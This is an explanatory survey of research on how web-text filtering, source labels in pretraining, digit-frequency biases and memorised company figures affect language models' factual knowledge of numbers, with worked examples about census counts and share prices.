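*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* mainly measures average loss on three datasets that contain few tables. C4's punctuation rule removes nearly all of them, FineWeb-Edu favours explanatory prose, and a language model wrote Cosmopedia. The average loss would hardly change even if unfiltered training greatly improved or damaged a model's knowledge of census counts. The paper also reports results on three multiple-choice benchmarks, covering school science, physical common sense and social situations. These benchmarks don't test recall of figures either, and their results were noisier but broadly similar. None of the models had post-training, so the study can't show whether a chat assistant built on unfiltered text would be more or less likely to say "I don't know".

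The paper's mathematical explanation also depends on separating good text from bad. It uses a simplified model that learns several tasks at once from inputs that never overlap. If the model is large enough, it learns each task as well as if the others were absent. Quote pages and encyclopedia articles might come close to having no overlap, but two pages that give different populations for the same town do overlap, and extra capacity alone will not resolve the conflict between them.

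The researchers accept that this kind of text can do harm. They expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, but argue that such errors are rare in Common Crawl. To check, they searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. They found 12 to 16 supporting pages for every contradicting one in astronomy, biology and medical genetics, and no contradicting pages in world religions. The balance could easily be worse for figures that change over time, because old pages with last year's number contradict the current one.

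An appendix to the paper gives a formula that is useful for judging filters on such facts. It treats a model's answer as a vote among training pages with a similar context. If P is the share of votes for the correct answer before filtering, the filter changes the loss on that answer by

log(P + (1 − P) × w/c),

where w is the share of wrong votes that the filter keeps and c is the share of correct votes that it keeps. The filter helps only if w is smaller than c.

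Suppose ten equally relevant pages state Ostwick's 2021 population. Eight have the correct count, mostly in tables, and two have a wrong count in prose. A rule that deletes tables might keep one of the eight correct pages and both wrong ones. The correct answer's share then falls from 80% to 33%, and the loss rises by log 2.4, or 0.88. A filter that removed just one wrong page would raise the share to 89% and lower the loss by 0.11. When most pages are already right, a careless filter can raise the loss far more than a careful one can lower it. For stable figures, this favours weak filtering well before training reaches 10³⁰ operations.

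The formula does not cover a town whose population appears nowhere in the training data. The pages with the most similar context are then those for other towns, and each adds weight to its own town's population. The model would produce a number of the right size in the right format, and keeping more pages on the same template might make it more confident. The loss on existing web text can't measure this error, because no page contains the question with the answer missing.

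Researchers could test this with modest computing resources. The Stanford team has released its configuration files, and its runs took from less than an hour to about three days on one machine with eight GPUs. A follow-up could add tables about invented towns to the 670-million-token sample, leave out some towns' counts, and train models with and without a filter that removes the tables. It could then measure how often each model gives the right count for towns whose counts were included, and how much probability it puts on a specific number for towns whose counts were left out.

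## Junk facts and source labels in controlled training

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that large models tolerate a lot of junk, as measured by average loss. Junk looks more harmful when researchers count the facts a model has learned. In an experiment with made-up biographies, small models stored up to 20 times less useful information when seven-eighths of their training text described people who rarely came up again. Putting one special token in front of the useful biographies undid most of the damage. Researchers have since tried similar labels on real web pages, with smaller and less consistent gains.

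### Measuring knowledge in bits

Knowledge capacity is the number of bits of factual information a model stores per parameter. To measure it, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models only on biographies of invented people. Each person has a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and the employer determines the city where they work. A program writes each biography by picking one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences, so the same facts appear in different wording.

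Because the attributes are random, the information in them is easy to measure. There are 263 possible employers, so a person's employer contains log₂ 263, or about 8 bits. A model that gives every employer the same probability has learned none of those bits. If it gives the right employer a probability of one half, it has learned about 7. All the attributes together contain 47.6 bits per person. The birth date accounts for about 16 of these, roughly as many as a five-digit census count would contain if all five-digit numbers were equally likely.

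The full measure also gives credit for knowing which names exist:

bits per parameter = N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss + log₂ S₀ − attribute loss) / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The losses are in bits and cover only the tokens that state a name or an attribute, so fluent wording does not lower them.

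Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, counting all wordings, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) later measured 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter using synthetic sequences, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of estimates at 2 to 4.

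At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 850 million five-digit census counts if it stored nothing else, so limited capacity is unlikely to be the main reason a model gets Ostwick's population wrong. How often the count appears and how much the wording around it varies probably matter more. In controlled training, models that saw only one fixed biography of each person could complete its sentences but could almost never answer questions about that person, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Models might have the same problem with a census count that appears only in copies of one table.

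### Seven-eighths junk

Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed biographies of two groups of people. One-eighth of the tokens came from biographies of a useful group of 50,000 to 1 million people. The rest came from junk biographies, drawn from a group of 100 million people so that each would rarely appear. With 50,000 useful people and 100 exposures each, a junk person appeared about 0.35 times on average. (A footnote in the paper gives 0.05, apparently calculated with one junk biography for every useful one instead of seven.) Training lasted eight times as long as it would have without junk, so the useful people still got all their exposures.

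The last column below is an estimate that divides the baseline of about 1 bit by the loss factors in the paper.

| Junk in the training mix | Exposures of useful facts | Useful bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| None | 1,000 | 2 |
| 100 million people | 100 | 0.05 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 0.33 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 0.67 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 0.77 |
| The same 1,000 people repeatedly | 100 | 1 |
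| 100 million people, with a token before useful text | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 million people, with a token before useful text | 300 | 1 |

Allen-Zhu and Li compare every junk run with a junk-free run at 100 exposures, which makes the losses at higher exposure counts look smaller. They report a 1.3-fold loss at 1,000 exposures, but a model trained without junk would store about 2 bits per parameter after that many exposures, so the loss at equal exposures is about 2.6-fold. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the damage, since they tried up to five learning rates for the runs with random junk.

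Random junk seems to do much of its harm by slowing learning. Tripling the exposures from 100 to 300 raised the stored information almost sevenfold, as if the models had barely begun to learn individual facts at 100. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar delay in models trained on similar biographies. The models first learned how common each attribute value was, then stalled before they began to connect particular people with their attributes. The delay shrank when some people appeared much more often than others, but it grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so a hundred million extra people could plausibly prolong it.

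Repeated junk did no measurable harm. The facts about 1,000 people total about 65,000 bits, which even the smallest models could hold. Once a model predicts those facts well, further copies hardly change its weights.

### Predictions for tickers and footers

The experiment used no web text, and its junk was harmful because the facts rarely recurred, not because they were numbers. Applying its results to numeric boilerplate is therefore an inference.

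A fixed footer such as "Prices delayed by at least 15 minutes" resembles the repeated junk, so it should take up almost none of the model's capacity. Training on it would still use computing power, but the experiment's results don't reflect this because it trains for longer. If the length of training were fixed, a mix that was seven-eighths footers would reduce 100 exposures of a useful fact to between 12 and 13.

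Tickers are more like the random junk. A row of past prices for Halvorsen Marine contains an opening price, a closing price and a trading volume that may never appear together again. If each price could end in any of 100 ways and the volume could be anything between 800,000 and 1.2 million, the row carries about 32 bits in four words. A biography carries 48 bits in about 50 words. The ticker therefore contains much more to memorise per word, and almost none of it is useful later.

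But a quote page is easy to recognise, whereas the junk biographies looked exactly like the useful ones. Template text in ordinary prose, such as the estate agent's listings, is closer to the junk biographies, since a model might see each price and floor area only once. A thousand such listings could therefore hinder learning more than a thousand bare price tables of the same length would. Near-duplicate removal deletes most of these listings, which may be one of its less obvious benefits.

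The 20-fold loss does not translate directly to real datasets, where numeric boilerplate makes up far less than seven-eighths of the tokens. A smaller share may not do proportionally less harm, because *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes thresholds in both model size and the share of factual text. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in the same series as Allen-Zhu and Li's, adds that infrequent junk data can have subtle random effects that depend heavily on how the rare samples are formatted. Most town populations probably appear fewer than 100 times in a training set. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment did not test facts that rare, but its trend suggests that rarer facts suffer more.

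### Why one token helped

Adding a special token before each useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. The token had no meaning at the start of training, so the models had to learn that the facts after it were worth storing.

A likely explanation is that the token lets a model process the two groups differently. Without it, an unfamiliar name could belong to either group, and training on each junk biography links a new name to an employer by changing the same weights that store the useful facts. With the token, the model can learn to look up the names that follow it and otherwise give each employer a probability of 1 in 263. This uniform prediction takes almost no capacity, and it is the best available for someone who was not in the training data.

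*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) gives some support for this explanation. It describes 35-million-parameter models trained on facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as biographies and as question-answer pairs. The two formats competed for capacity, and accuracy on the biographies improved when each format had its own set of tokens.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that web addresses could have the same effect. If every Wikipedia paragraph began with "wikipedia.org", a model could learn that Wikipedia's facts are worth storing. Placing a document's source, or other information about it, before its text during training is called metadata conditioning.

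### Web addresses in pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tests this on real web pages with a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each page begins with its site's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The address is part of the input, but the model is not trained to predict it. The last 10% of training uses ordinary text, because users will not normally put an address before their questions.

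That final phase is essential. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, then ran them on ten tests without giving them an address and averaged the scores.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3 |
| Addresses on a random 90% of pages | 56.4 |
| MeCo: addresses first, ordinary text last | 56.7 |
| No addresses, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |

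MeCo matched ordinary training with a third less data. But half of its one-point gain came from one test, OpenBookQA, and its score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, rose only 0.2 points. Each result comes from one training run, although Gao and colleagues also found gains with two other datasets and with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

Replacing each address with its own random string gave the same average, so this gain did not depend on what the addresses meant. Keeping only endings such as "org" gave 56.2. The gain seems to come from labels that show which pages share a site. This could be useful for numeric pages, since a site full of share prices would have a different label from a statistics office even if their tables looked alike.

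The meaning of an address does matter when a user puts it in the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6 with that of the anonymous forum 4chan. When Gao and colleagues chose a suitable made-up address for each of the ten tests, the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. An address cannot add a fact that the model never learned, so these gains must come from better use of what it had already learned. If the model never learned a census count, an address might only make the number it produces look more official.

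### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software. They did get a gain by labelling text with full web addresses and mixing in 10% unlabelled text throughout training instead of saving it for the end. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were nearly equal, at 46.9 with addresses and 46.7 without.

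Whole-number quality scores and broad topic labels did not speed up training in that study. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that more detailed versions did. It used the FineWeb-Edu classifier's score both rounded to 3, 4 or 5 and in tenths of a point. The averages below cover nine tests with five worked examples.

| Label before the text | Average score |
|---|---|
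| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 |
| Quality score, in tenths | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, open-ended | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every page | 47.1 |

The model with detailed quality scores also needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, but its final score was only 0.6 points higher. Five new tokens that carried no information about the page gave two-thirds of this improvement, so the quality information itself may have contributed little. Combining addresses with quality scores gave no lasting benefit.

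Addresses also lowered the training loss, but the follow-up found that a lower loss is a poor guide to what a model has learned. The end of an address often summarises the page, so the model can copy words from it. An address ending in "ostwick-population-2021" would make the title easier to predict without revealing the population count.

### Labels and short prompts

Most questions to a chatbot are short and unlabeled. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested such cases with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* A program generated each sentence in five steps, choosing one of two sets of rules at each step, which gives 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sentences began with labels for some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the models the unlabeled start of a sentence and measured how often they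 completed it grammatically.

| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Three steps labelled | All five steps labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the label, then

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) × p(j | x).

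The model has to infer the kind of text from the prompt, p(j | x), and then continue text of that kind, p(y | x, j). Labels make the continuation easier to learn, but they also reveal the kind of text, so the model learns to infer it less well. A long prompt makes up for this by containing more clues.

The fall from 81% to 0% may exaggerate the effect. Average loss was almost identical with and without labels at every position the researchers checked, and sentences sampled from equally good predictions should be about equally grammatical. The researchers may have always picked the most likely next symbol rather than sampling, in which case a small difference in the predictions could change every completion. In Fan and colleagues' web experiments, address labels didn't improve results on short prompts, but they didn't clearly harm them either.

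A question such as "What was the population of Ostwick in 2021?" gives few clues about what kind of source should answer it. If the effect carries over to web text, a model trained with source labels might be less likely than one trained without them to answer like a statistics office.

### Calibration, abstention and invented numbers

Of the studies that tested labels, only Higuchi and colleagues measured calibration. They grouped next-symbol predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Labels made no significant difference. This result is weak evidence about figures, because an average over all predictions can look good even if a model is badly overconfident about a few of them. The models in this test were about equally well calibrated even though they differed greatly on short prompts.

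None of these studies measured abstention or counted invented numbers. MeCo raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 35.2 to 38.5. However, ordinary training on more data raised it to 37.8, and the score doesn't show whether a model would abstain when it lacks a figure.

Fan and colleagues came closer to measuring invention when they used labels to steer free text. In their first study, they computed the model's raw scores for each next token with and without a label, then exaggerated the difference:

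adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1.5, GPT-4o generally rated the continuations higher on a combination of coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. But when the label was the address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with "150 years of medical excellence" and credited the city with discovering insulin and X-rays. With a fashion-blog label and γ = 4, it wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery. So a label can push a model towards claims that suit the source, whether or not they are true.

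Zucchet and colleagues used no source labels or junk facts, but they did test models on people absent from the training data. The models became overconfident about these people as soon as they began to learn facts about particular individuals. Before that, they gave each value a probability based on how common it was, which is the right way to predict facts about an unknown person.

A label that improves recall might therefore also encourage invention. A model whose learning was slowed by junk data might recall few facts but still have suitably low confidence in its answers about unfamiliar names. Adding the token could restore both the recall and the overconfidence. This would be easy to test in Allen-Zhu and Li's setup by putting the token before the name of someone absent from the training data and measuring how much probability the model gives to any single birth date.

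### Labelling a page or deleting it

If a developer knows exactly which text is junk, deleting it works better than labelling. In the biography experiment, a model trained on useful text alone stored 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Training on labelled text mixed with junk took 300 exposures to reach the same level and, counting the junk, 24 times as many tokens.

Labels are more attractive when a filter makes mistakes. A rule that deletes the Osmere table removes its 27 census counts from the training data, but a model can still learn them if the table is only mislabeled. Gao and colleagues compared MeCo with a model trained on the top 70% of a larger pool of pages, as ranked by the DCLM classifier. The filtered model scored 56.0 and MeCo scored 56.7. However, the same classifier had already selected the pages in that pool, so a second round of filtering probably had little bad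 text left to remove.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents on five qualities, including writing style and factual accuracy, and put a label from "low" to "high" before the text. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with these labels averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same documents without labels. This does not show whether labelling a poor document is better than deleting it. Only the mathematics and programming documents had labels in that run, and most of the improvement was in those subjects. In a separate comparison, labelling everything gave almost the same average as labelling only the 15% of data about mathematics and code. The researchers describe the ratings as noisier on Common Crawl pages.

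A single quality rating also works poorly for numeric pages. A census table might score badly for style and well for facts, and get the same "medium" label as a mediocre blog post. A source label would be more informative, especially when pages disagree. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of fictional chatbots from two invented news outlets, along with unattributed descriptions that more often matched one of them. The models learned to repeat the claims of the more reliable outlet. Similarly, a model might learn to prefer a statistics office's count for Ostwick to one from an old travel site.

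Source labels are already used at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes pretraining with the content type, language, domain and source placed before each text. For figures that change, adding the date could help a model keep the 2011 and 2021 counts apart.

Developers could also label the junk instead of the useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this worked too, but thought it impractical because junk comes from so many websites. This is less of a problem for numeric boilerplate, because the 80% letter rule already picks out number-heavy pages from any site. A pipeline could keep the pages that fail the rule and put the same token before each one. Comparing the resulting model with one trained without those pages would show whether labeling them preserves knowledge of census counts while limiting the harm from tickers.

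## Digit frequencies and wrong digits

Web text may also influence a model's numbers through how often each digit appears, regardless of particular facts. Some digits are much more common than others, and a model that is uncertain about a digit might produce a common one. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) argue in *Benford's Curse* that this happens in arithmetic. They show convincingly that open models overproduce small digits, but their evidence that web text is the cause is much weaker.

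### Benford's law and the corpus

Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with each digit d from 1 to 9 in many real collections, such as populations and company accounts:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the leading digit is 1 with probability log₁₀ 2, or 30.1%, and 9 with probability log₁₀(10/9), or 4.6%. Population growth helps explain the difference. A town must double in size to get from 10,000 people to 20,000, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 90,000 to 100,000, so at a steady percentage rate its population spends much longer with a leading 1 than with a leading 9.

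Later digits are more evenly distributed. Under the same law, the second digit is 1 in 11.4% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%, and third digits are almost uniform. Across all the digits of three-digit numbers, about 17% would be ones and 8% nines.

Shao and colleagues counted digits in OLMo-mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection used to train the open OLMo 2 models, and report that the frequencies closely match Benford's law. They don't specify whether they counted leading digits or all digits, though a close match suggests leading digits. This matters because the models they examine most closely process numbers one digit at a time, so they train on every digit. The frequencies across all digits are probably much less skewed than those Benford's law gives for leading digits.

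### Seven tasks with balanced answers

To measure digit preferences, Shao and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks with over 1,000 questions each:

- addition and subtraction
- multiplication
- division
- evaluating a function
- finding a root to the nearest integer
- solving a linear equation
- continuing a sequence

The questions were chosen so that the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers. If a model made no mistakes, 10% of the digits in its answers would be 1s.

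All six open models tested produced too many small digits, especially 1. Ones often made up more than 12% of Mistral-7B's digits, while 8 and 9 each made up well below 10%. On the root task, 21.6% of its digits were ones.

For each wrong answer, Shao and colleagues also recorded the first digit that differed from the correct one. In Mistral's answers, these digits were more skewed than its digits overall and closely followed Benford's law. This partly repeats the finding of an overall skew, because the overall count includes correct digits, which are balanced by design and dilute the skew. The design also balances digits across whole answers, but not at each position. No whole-number answer above zero starts with 0, for example, so some of the skew could come from errors at the start of an answer.

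The preference may also affect how models process their input. When Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last term of a sequence ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, it used 1.81 instead of 8.26. It made fewer such mistakes when the correct digit was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9.

### Tracing the preference to neurons

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a running vector. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion after earlier layers to show which tokens score highest at that point. Shao and colleagues used it on answers where the model was very uncertain. The scores of larger digits rose gradually, while 1 showed little advantage until the last few layers, when its score rose quickly.

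Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. To find out which part favours small digits, the researchers ranked all the tokens by score and calculated

selectivity for digit d = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) / (rank of digit d).

If the ranks of the ten digits add up to 500 and the digit 1 ranks fifth, its selectivity is 100. In the late layers, the running vector's selectivity closely tracked that of the feed-forward output but hardly tracked that of attention. The preference for small digits also appears in these layers, so the feed-forward networks are its most likely source.

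Each of the thousands of neurons in a feed-forward network adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. Shao and colleagues scored these vectors too. In four models, the neurons most selective for 1 had higher scores than those most selective for 7. Each digit's total selectivity had a correlation of 0.949 with its frequency in the OLMo corpus.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is calculated from at most ten digits. Any preference that starts high at 1 and tails off will correlate strongly with Benford's law, and one proportional to 1/d, for instance, has a correlation of 0.997. Also, the four models were made by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, which have not published their training data. OLMo is the obvious model to compare with its own corpus, but Shao and colleagues left it out of the first-error analysis because its tokenizer combines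 several digits into one token.

### Removing the neurons that favour 1

The researchers then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The table shows their results averaged over four of the tasks. The share of correct answers that became wrong is calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Ones before | Ones after | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
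|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.0% | 10.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% | +0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 3.9% | +0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 1.6% | +0.1 |

(Repaired and broken answers are shares of all questions. Rounding explains the small mismatch for Qwen.)

Turning the neurons off broke about 11 answers for every 12 it repaired. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is coarse and describe it as a probe, not a general fix. They argue that the repairs show the preference causes errors, because many of the repaired answers had contained a stray small digit. In one, the model had correctly reached −5240 = 524p but then wrote −5241 in the next step. With the neurons off, it copied the number correctly.

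Some errors probably arise this way, but the models that lost more ones didn't consistently have more wrong answers corrected. Mistral and Llama 2 lost the most ones and had the fewest corrections. On linear equations, Gemma's share of ones barely fell, from 11.04% to 10.98%, but 2.1% of its answers went from wrong to right. Almost any small disturbance might make some borderline answers right and others wrong. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how many, but the reported comparison is only with the intact model. The procedure also forced the model to choose a digit at the affected steps, which could have changed some answers.

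The most informative result is Mistral's on the root task, where its share of ones fell by half, from 21.6% to 10.7%, but its accuracy stayed below 1%. When a model can't work out an answer, removing its bias toward one digit mostly changes which wrong number it invents.

### Where the preference comes from

The abstract of *Benford's Curse* describes the results as causal evidence that digit bias from pretraining can carry over into a model's behaviour. The limitations section says the paper does not claim that digit frequencies in the training data cause the biased output, because showing that would require controlled changes to training. This more cautious reading is better, because switching off a neuron shows what the neuron does in the trained model but not how training produced it.

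Huang and Liu (2026) draw this distinction in a similar experiment in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 40 in various wordings. Switching off one neuron raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%. In a related test, switching off any of 100 random neurons with similar weights raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.3 percentage points. However, Huang and Liu leave open how training gave the model its preferences.

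In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. In one version of the data, they replaced every number with a random draw from all the numbers in the data, which kept each number's frequency but removed its connection with the text. The model's internal representations of numbers still had the usual repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which also appear in the raw frequencies. But a simple classifier trying to identify a number's last digit from these representations scored only at chance, compared with 0.85 for ordinary text on a scale where 1 is perfect.

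Frequencies alone can therefore affect a model's weights, which makes the explanation in *Benford's Curse* more plausible. But Fu and colleagues kept the frequencies the same and changed everything else about the numbers. Testing the effect on generated digits would require changing only the frequencies, for example by adding the same synthetic tables to two training sets, with leading digits evenly distributed in one and skewed in the other.

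### Carries, parity and tokens

Other studies explain many wrong digits without assuming that models prefer small ones. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. In most errors, the model either shifted one number sideways before adding or got a carry wrong where a column summed to 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

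In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B adding three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the carry errors arise because the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column sums to 14 and the units to 11, so the quantity carried into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1. If the quantity were 1.98, a little internal noise could push it over 2 and make the next digit one too high. Consistent with this, errors clustered where the quantity was close to a whole number.

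But carry errors can't explain the excess of ones. If the correct digits are evenly spread, moving some of them up or down by one leaves them evenly spread. A model could make carry errors and also favour small digits when its prediction is very uncertain.

Multiplication errors provide a more direct test. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. Bolton and colleagues calculated from the model's digit frequencies that this would have happened about 44% of the time if the model had defaulted to the digits it produces most often. So most of these errors came from a partly correct calculation. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B were close to chance, at 45% and 44%. They were also much less accurate, so their wrong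 digits may have been closer to guesses and more affected by a digit preference.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Two of the Osmere census counts, 9982 and 13902, would likewise become 998|2 and 139|02. To add them, the model has to combine tokens that stand for different place values. Grouping from the right would give 9|982 and 13|902, whose tokens match in place value.

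This probably explains some of GPT-5's errors. It also groups digits in threes from the left, and Bie and colleagues found that it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. But models that used single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats tokenisation and the mix of numbers in the training data as separate sources of error, so changing one would not necessarily fix errors caused by the other.

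Tools can also reduce arithmetic errors without any change to the training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer mistakes when it could run code. But a calculator can't supply a missing fact such as a town's population, and none of these experiments tested recalled facts.

### Digit frequencies after filtering

Even if web text teaches models to favour small digits, deleting numeric boilerplate would probably not remove the preference, because accurate numbers are skewed in the same way. In *Not so random*, Steckles (2025) describes how forensic accountants treat departures from Benford's law as a sign of fabricated data. The skew also appears in ordinary web pages. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) counted 6 million whole numbers in OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and found that a number's frequency is roughly proportional to its size to the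 power −0.77. At that rate, about a quarter of two-digit numbers would start with 1.

Some boilerplate is less skewed towards 1. Every share price on the longer Halvorsen page starts with 4, and shops often set prices such as £9.99. Removing such pages might skew the remaining digits slightly more towards 1.

It is also unclear whether developers should want an even spread. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) trained small models to find the largest number that divides two others. It compared training on pairs drawn evenly from the whole range with training on pairs in which small numbers were much more common, roughly as Benford's law implies. Depending on the number base, accuracy was 61% to 97% with the even spread and 94% to 99% with the skewed one. The skewed spread probably helped because the small numbers gave the model easy cases to learn first.

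Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues compared nine base models and the four datasets they were trained on. Models whose data contained relatively more large numbers represented those numbers as further apart, and models that did so were better at telling which of two numbers was larger. Awad and colleagues call this evidence correlational. If it holds, a filter that deletes census tables could do harm, because those tables are full of large numbers.

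Fu and colleagues give another reason to keep tables in the training data. Their classifier scored 0.45 at reading last digits from the model's representations when each training sequence contained only one number, and 0.77 when sequences contained up to eight. Models seem to learn how numbers work partly by seeing them together, and tables put many numbers side by side.

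## Company revenues and share prices recalled from memory

None of the digit experiments asked models for facts they could have learned from web pages. Company revenues and share prices make a good test because official records give the true values and the same figures appear in news stories, company filings, price tables and quote pages. Models recall many of these figures, mainly for large companies and recent years. They also decline fewer questions about large companies, so they can give both more correct and more wrong figures.

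### 197,011 questions about revenue

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, collected 197,011 yearly revenue figures for 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges between 1980 and 2022. For each figure, they asked the models a plain question, such as "What was the revenue of Apple in financial year 2017?", without examples or reference text. A program then looked for a number in the reply and put it into one of three groups:

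- correct, if the number was less than 10% away from the true revenue
- wrong, if it was 10% or more away
- no figure, if the reply contained no number

Llama 3 70B gave a correct figure for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but only 6.32% in 1995, probably because the web has much more text about 2017. US companies' accounts have been freely available online since 1995, so a lack of public records doesn't explain the difference. The trend also appeared among 430 companies listed in all 43 years, so it doesn't come from companies joining and leaving the stock market. All four models that answered the full set did worse again on 2021 and 2022, which Shah and colleagues could not explain.

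The 10% margin makes recall look somewhat better than it is for slow-growing companies. If revenue grows by 3% a year, a model that remembers one year's figure can repeat it for the three years on either side and still score as correct. For a fast-growing company, last year's true revenue would count as wrong, and Shah and colleagues call every wrong figure a hallucination, even one that is real but misdated. Their findings were similar with margins of 5% and 20%, but no margin distinguishes misdated figures from invented ones.

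### Why both kinds of answer increase with company size

To measure the effect of company size, Shah and colleagues fitted this equation twice, once for correct figures and once for wrong ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(market value) + year effect

Here p is the probability of that kind of answer, and p / (1 − p) is its odds. A tenfold increase in market value adds β to the logarithm of the odds, so it multiplies the odds by e^β. For Llama 3 70B, such an increase multiplies the odds of a correct figure by 2.7 (β = 1.0091) and the odds of a wrong one by 1.2 (β = 0.1914).

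| Model | Odds of a correct figure, company ten times larger | Odds of a wrong figure, company ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

Both can increase because the share of replies without a figure falls. The next table applies Llama 3 70B's multipliers to an invented smaller company.

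| Reply | Smaller company | Company ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | 20% | 41% |
| Wrong figure | 30% | 34% |
| No figure | 50% | 25% |

The model gives a slightly higher number of wrong figures about the larger company, but each figure it gives is more likely to be right. Wrong figures make up 60% of the numbers it states about the smaller company and less than half of those about the larger one. This share matters more than either multiplier to someone deciding whether to trust a number.

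Shah and colleagues use a different measure for the trend over time. Their yearly hallucination rate is the number of wrong figures divided by the number of all failures, which include both wrong figures and replies without a figure. In the example above, this rate would jump from 38% to 58%, although wrong figures rose only from 30% to 34% of all questions.

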